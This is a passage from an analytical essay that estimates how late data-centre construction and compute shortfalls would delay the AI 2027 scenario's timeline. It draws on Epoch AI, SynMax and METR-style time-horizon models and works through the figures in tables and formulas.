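Cleanview's count of 58 GW under construction in November 2026 is hard to reconcile with this. Those buildings already have foundations and steel, so at the median pace much of the total should open by the end of 2027. Some of it may be in large campuses that will open in stages into 2028 and beyond, and some buildings may be finished before they have power. But if even half of the 58 GW opened during 2027, SynMax's forecast would be too low and AI 2027's figure for the United States would be achievable.

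## How much a construction delay moves a scenario's dates

SynMax's forecast for 2027 falls well short of what the AI 2027 scenario requires. But when computing power more than doubles every year, even a large shortfall may delay the scenario by only a few months.

### Scheduling backwards

A simple check is to start from the date when a scenario needs a data centre and count back to the latest date when work could have begun. For a gigawatt (GW) running by the end of December 2027, this gives:

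| Time from land clearing | Basis | Clearing had to begin by |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 months | Colossus 2's time to 1 GW, at most | Mid-September 2026 |
| 18 months | SynMax's typical build | June 2026 |
| 2–2.5 years | Epoch AI's median to 1 GW | June–December 2025 |
| 3.6 years | Slowest gigawatt site Epoch AI tracked | May 2024 |

The last row uses the upper end of the range in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). For a whole gigawatt campus, Epoch AI's median is a better guide than the 18-month figure, which mostly describes smaller projects.

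By December 2026 all of these dates had passed, and the deadlines to apply for permits were even earlier. Bontigui and colleagues allow 12 to 13 months for permits before construction, so a developer building at the 18-month pace had to apply by about June 2025. A developer who applies in December 2026 and builds at the same pace would open in mid-2029.

The biggest future sites fit this pattern. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that three campuses would set new records for computing capacity between October 2027 and January 2028: Goodnight in Texas, QTS's site in Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion. Its data include an entry for each campus, dated between December 2024 and May 2025, with no computing power yet. The projected records come 28 to 36 months after those entries. Epoch AI thinks future sites are more likely to open late than early.

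A scenario's next 18 months therefore depend mostly on sites already under construction. New moratoriums and lawsuits mainly affect later years. The exceptions are approvals a developer needs at the end of a project, such as ERCOT's permission to energise or the air permit for Project Jupiter's power plant.

### Turning late gigawatts into months

Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power should grow by a factor *g* in a year. If the stock starts at 1, companies should add *g* − 1 during the year and finish with *g*. If a share *f* of those additions isn't running at the end of the year, the actual stock is *g* − *f*(*g* − 1). The planned path would have reached that amount earlier, and the gap between the two dates is the delay:

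**delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − *f*(1 − 1/*g*))) / ln *g***

Here ln is the natural logarithm. AI 2027's compute forecast has the world's stock growing 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's growing 3.4-fold:

| Share of the year's additions missing | World stock below plan | Delay for the world | Delay for the leading company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.8 months | 0.7 months |
| 30% | 17% | 2.7 months | 2.3 months |
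| 50% | 28% | 4.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 100% | 56% | 12 months | 12 months |

The delays are short because the old chips keep running and planned growth is so fast. The exact growth rate makes little difference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With *g* at 2.5, a 30% shortfall causes a delay of 2.6 months, and a 50% shortfall causes a delay of 4.7 months.

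The choice of *f* matters much more, and it has to be the share of the scenario's own planned capacity that is missing. AI 2027 never relied on all the announced capacity, so *f* can't be taken from SynMax, which expects about two-thirds of the capacity claimed for 2026 not to open that year. Using that figure would give a delay of almost seven months.

If the United States adds 22 GW in 2027, in line with SynMax's forecast, and three-quarters of it is for AI, AI would get 16.5 GW instead of the 27 GW that AI 2027's figures imply. The missing 10.5 GW is 32% of the 33 GW that the world should add, so the path would be about 2.9 months behind, assuming the rest of the world builds on schedule.

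The formula also assumes smooth growth and treats all computing power as interchangeable, wherever it is, so it can't show the effect on a company that needs one particular campus. It assumes, too, that every chip without a new building stays idle. Companies could instead replace older chips in existing buildings with new ones, which do more computing with the same electricity. According to Dean, the chips available at the end of 2024 needed about 9 GW. Replacing all of them with 2027 models would recover around 40% of the computing power lost with the 10.5 GW and cut the delay to less than two months. This would be expensive, though, and many older halls would need new cooling systems.

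### A slip and a lasting slowdown

The effect on later years depends on whether builders catch up. If the late buildings open in the spring and the next ones are on time, computing power returns to its planned path. If every later building is three months late, the path stays three months behind. The gap grows only if each year adds a new shortfall that builders don't make up.

AI 2027 needs the world's stock to grow roughly tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. This is how long tenfold growth takes in four cases:

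| Case | Yearly growth | Time to grow tenfold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 2.25x | 2.8 years | None |
| 30% of one year's additions missing | 2.25x in other years | 3.1 years | 2.7 months |
| A new 30% shortfall every year | 1.875x | 3.7 years | 10 months |
| Growth rate halves | 1.5x | 5.7 years | 34 months |

In the last case, the stock takes two years to grow as much as it should in one. Similarly, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that long-range AI forecasts are much more sensitive to the speed of progress than to a one-time change in its level.

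Construction could cause a lasting slowdown if bigger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but needs one to two years for a new data centre, two to three years for a very large one or its power plant, and four to five years for a new chip factory. As a rule of thumb, the article adds about a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in a company's computing power.

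Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so a longer wait delays the next investment too. On these assumptions, a trillion-dollar cluster is delayed from around 2030 to around 2035.

The direction of this argument seems right, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The same article gives the added lead time as eight months in another passage and says that four is plausible. It also expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, which now looks too late, given that Epoch AI later projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028. Chip sales don't show a clear slowdown either. Epoch AI found some signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant. (Sales can also keep growing for a while when buildings are late.)

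Growth in computing power may slow after 2027 even if every building opens on time. Dean expects a wafer shortage to reduce yearly growth in chip production from 1.65x to around 1.25x. If chip designs kept improving at the same rate, computing power would then grow about 1.7x a year. Builders could also catch up, because slower growth in chip production would require fewer new buildings.

### From late chips to late AI

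The formula gives the delay in computing power, but AI capability may be delayed by a different amount. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker study this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They measure capability by an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. The research organisation METR found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

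The model has two equations:

- *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)
- d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. In the second, how fast algorithms improve depends on the compute available for experiments, *E*, and on how much harder each new idea is to find. Eventually, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Because training and algorithmic progress both depend on compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

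Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress is limited by compute and not by the supply of researchers, human or AI. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own software ever faster without more chips. Much of AI 2027's second half depends on something close to such a singularity. Adding human researchers to the model as a separate input makes little difference on its own, since halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

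To test the link with training compute, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model was trained. The fit is good, but two families are a small sample, and the gains seemed to shrink at the top end.

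If compute growth slows from about 2028, as it does under OpenAI's own spending projections, AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays result from a lasting slowdown, and they are longer for harder tasks because more of the progress has to happen after growth has slowed.

A single delay has a much smaller effect. In their estimate, the time horizon rises with training compute to the power of 0.454 if algorithms stay the same. With 17% less compute, the time horizon would be about 8% shorter, a loss of less than a month of progress on the seven-month trend. The loss would grow if researchers also had fewer chips for their experiments.

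A different model gives a similar result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year. Combined growth is 13-fold a year, so a 17% shortfall in compute is equivalent to a delay of about 0.85 months. Using Kwa's ranges for the other inputs, research would also go 9% to 15% slower until the missing chips arrived, which would add roughly another month if they took a year to arrive.

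These estimated shifts of one or two months are tiny compared with the other uncertainties. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, mainly because it models the automation of AI research differently. According to Kwa, changing only the new model's assumption about whether time horizons grow ever faster can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

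A construction delay could matter more late in a scenario. In the AI Futures Project's model, once AI systems do all the coding, the shortage of compute for experiments increasingly limits progress. Some of its simulations go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more compute. In those cases, a late campus could delay superintelligence by about the same amount of time.

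### Moving chips and joining sites

A leading company could make up for late construction by taking a larger share of existing chips. If the world's stock were 17% below plan, a company due to have 20% of it would need 24% to have as many chips as planned. If half the year's additions were missing, it would need 28%.

But AI 2027 already assumes a large increase in the leading company's share of the world's computing power. Dean projects that this share will rise from about 5% in 2024 to 20% in 2027, which is why the company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year while the world's grows 2.25-fold. Any further increase in its share would have to come from competitors, who also want more chips.

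The company can also move chips between uses. Epoch AI thinks that by giving training a larger share of their compute, AI companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slows. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, serving customers takes only 13% of the leader's compute. Stopping that service wouldn't quite make up for a 17% shortfall, and it would cut off the revenue that pays for the chips.

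Training one model across several sites helps when one campus is late. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* says Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were both trained on multiple clusters, though these weren't necessarily on distant campuses. In June 2026 Epoch AI described linking several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the largest scale. Dean expects the biggest training runs to use two or three data centres.

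Companies may have to combine sites or lengthen training runs sooner than they expected. In its November 2025 overview, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, and expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to have twice that. But in the June 2026 projections, the first site above 2.5 million is QTS Cedar Rapids, in mid-November 2027. If that campus is late, a company that wants to stay on the trend will have to do one or the other.

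Longer training may not help much by then. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the largest models will reach this limit around 2027. IFP's limit of 14 months would allow longer runs.

Joining sites adds no chips to the world's total, though it can use spare power in places that couldn't support a gigawatt campus. AI 2027 also depends on joining sites less than most scenarios do, because its leading company concentrates on experiments in 2027, and these can run on separate sites.

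### Better algorithms

Better algorithms let a company get the same result from fewer chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, although their 95% range runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold. At the 3.5-fold rate, less than two months of progress would make up for a 17% shortfall in compute.

Forecasts already include this progress, so to cancel out a delay, algorithms would have to improve faster than forecast, with fewer chips available for experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies a key question, which is whether researchers can find important improvements on small models or need a lot of compute to show that they work. Late data centres would hardly slow research if small experiments are enough, but otherwise the shortage of chips would slow the algorithmic progress that was supposed to compensate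 for it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* takes a middle position, predicting that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat but that extra investment in algorithms will make up part of the difference. That seems the most reasonable assumption for a delay of a few months, since a company short of chips has a strong reason to use them more efficiently.

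### Emergency powers

In AI 2027, the government's plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's competitors would multiply OpenBrain's chips by 2.5, about as much as nine months of planned growth would. For OpenBrain alone, that would more than make up for a year in which half the world's new capacity was late.

Emergency powers are less effective for construction. They can shorten a federal review, as the Interior Department did for Project Jupiter's pipeline, but FERC still had not approved that pipeline months later. They can also move a project to the front of the queue for transformers, but then another project waits longer.

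Waivers would help most at finished buildings that lack electricity. If the federal government could waive the rules for temporary turbines in January 2027, a site like Jupiter might open that year. A waiver for a campus where nobody had cleared the land would have almost no effect in 2027.

Epoch AI's article on lead times suggests that enough political will and money could shorten schedules, for example through an "AI Manhattan Project", and that developers could start on permits before they have funding. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much extra spending shortens lead times, and doesn't expect these measures to prevent a slowdown.

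### Can AI speed up construction?

AI is most likely to help with planning and paperwork. It could draft permit applications, check them for missing documents and run grid studies, which would be useful to utilities that can't hire enough planners. An AI check might have shown that the Green Chile application lacked a finding from the state's historic preservation office.

Faster software doesn't shorten a legal waiting period, such as 30 days for the public to object, because only a legislature or regulator can do that. Opponents could also use AI to write detailed objections and find procedural mistakes, which might make some reviews longer.

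Here is an invented project in which AI prepares the documents almost instantly and halves the time officials need to review them:

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design and applications | 3 months | Almost none |
| Official review | 6 months | 3 months |
| Legal waiting periods | 3 months | 3 months |
| Construction and commissioning | 18 months | 18 months |
| Total | 30 months | 24 months |

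Saving six months helps a lot, but the project still takes 80% as long as before. In Kwa's model, the tasks that people still have to do similarly limit the speed of AI research. Faster permitting also comes too late for a 2027 deadline, because most of the sites that matter for that year already have their permits.

Better planning during construction could help sooner. At Abilene, contractors avoided about four months of delay by reorganising the work after an equipment swap. If AI could do such planning routinely and shorten fit-out and commissioning by 20%, a typical project would save two to four months. That is about as long as the delay from a 30% shortfall, so it could matter in 2027 if contractors adopted the tools early in the year.

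The physical work will be harder to speed up. Fit-out is very labour-intensive, and someone has to manufacture robots before they can do any of it. Epoch AI considers faster construction through robotics possible but very speculative. The AI Futures Project leaves automated hardware production out of its model. It notes that such automation has longer lead times than software research, but thinks it might make a substantial difference within a year. In AI 2027 that year would be 2028, too late to affect the scenario's main dates.
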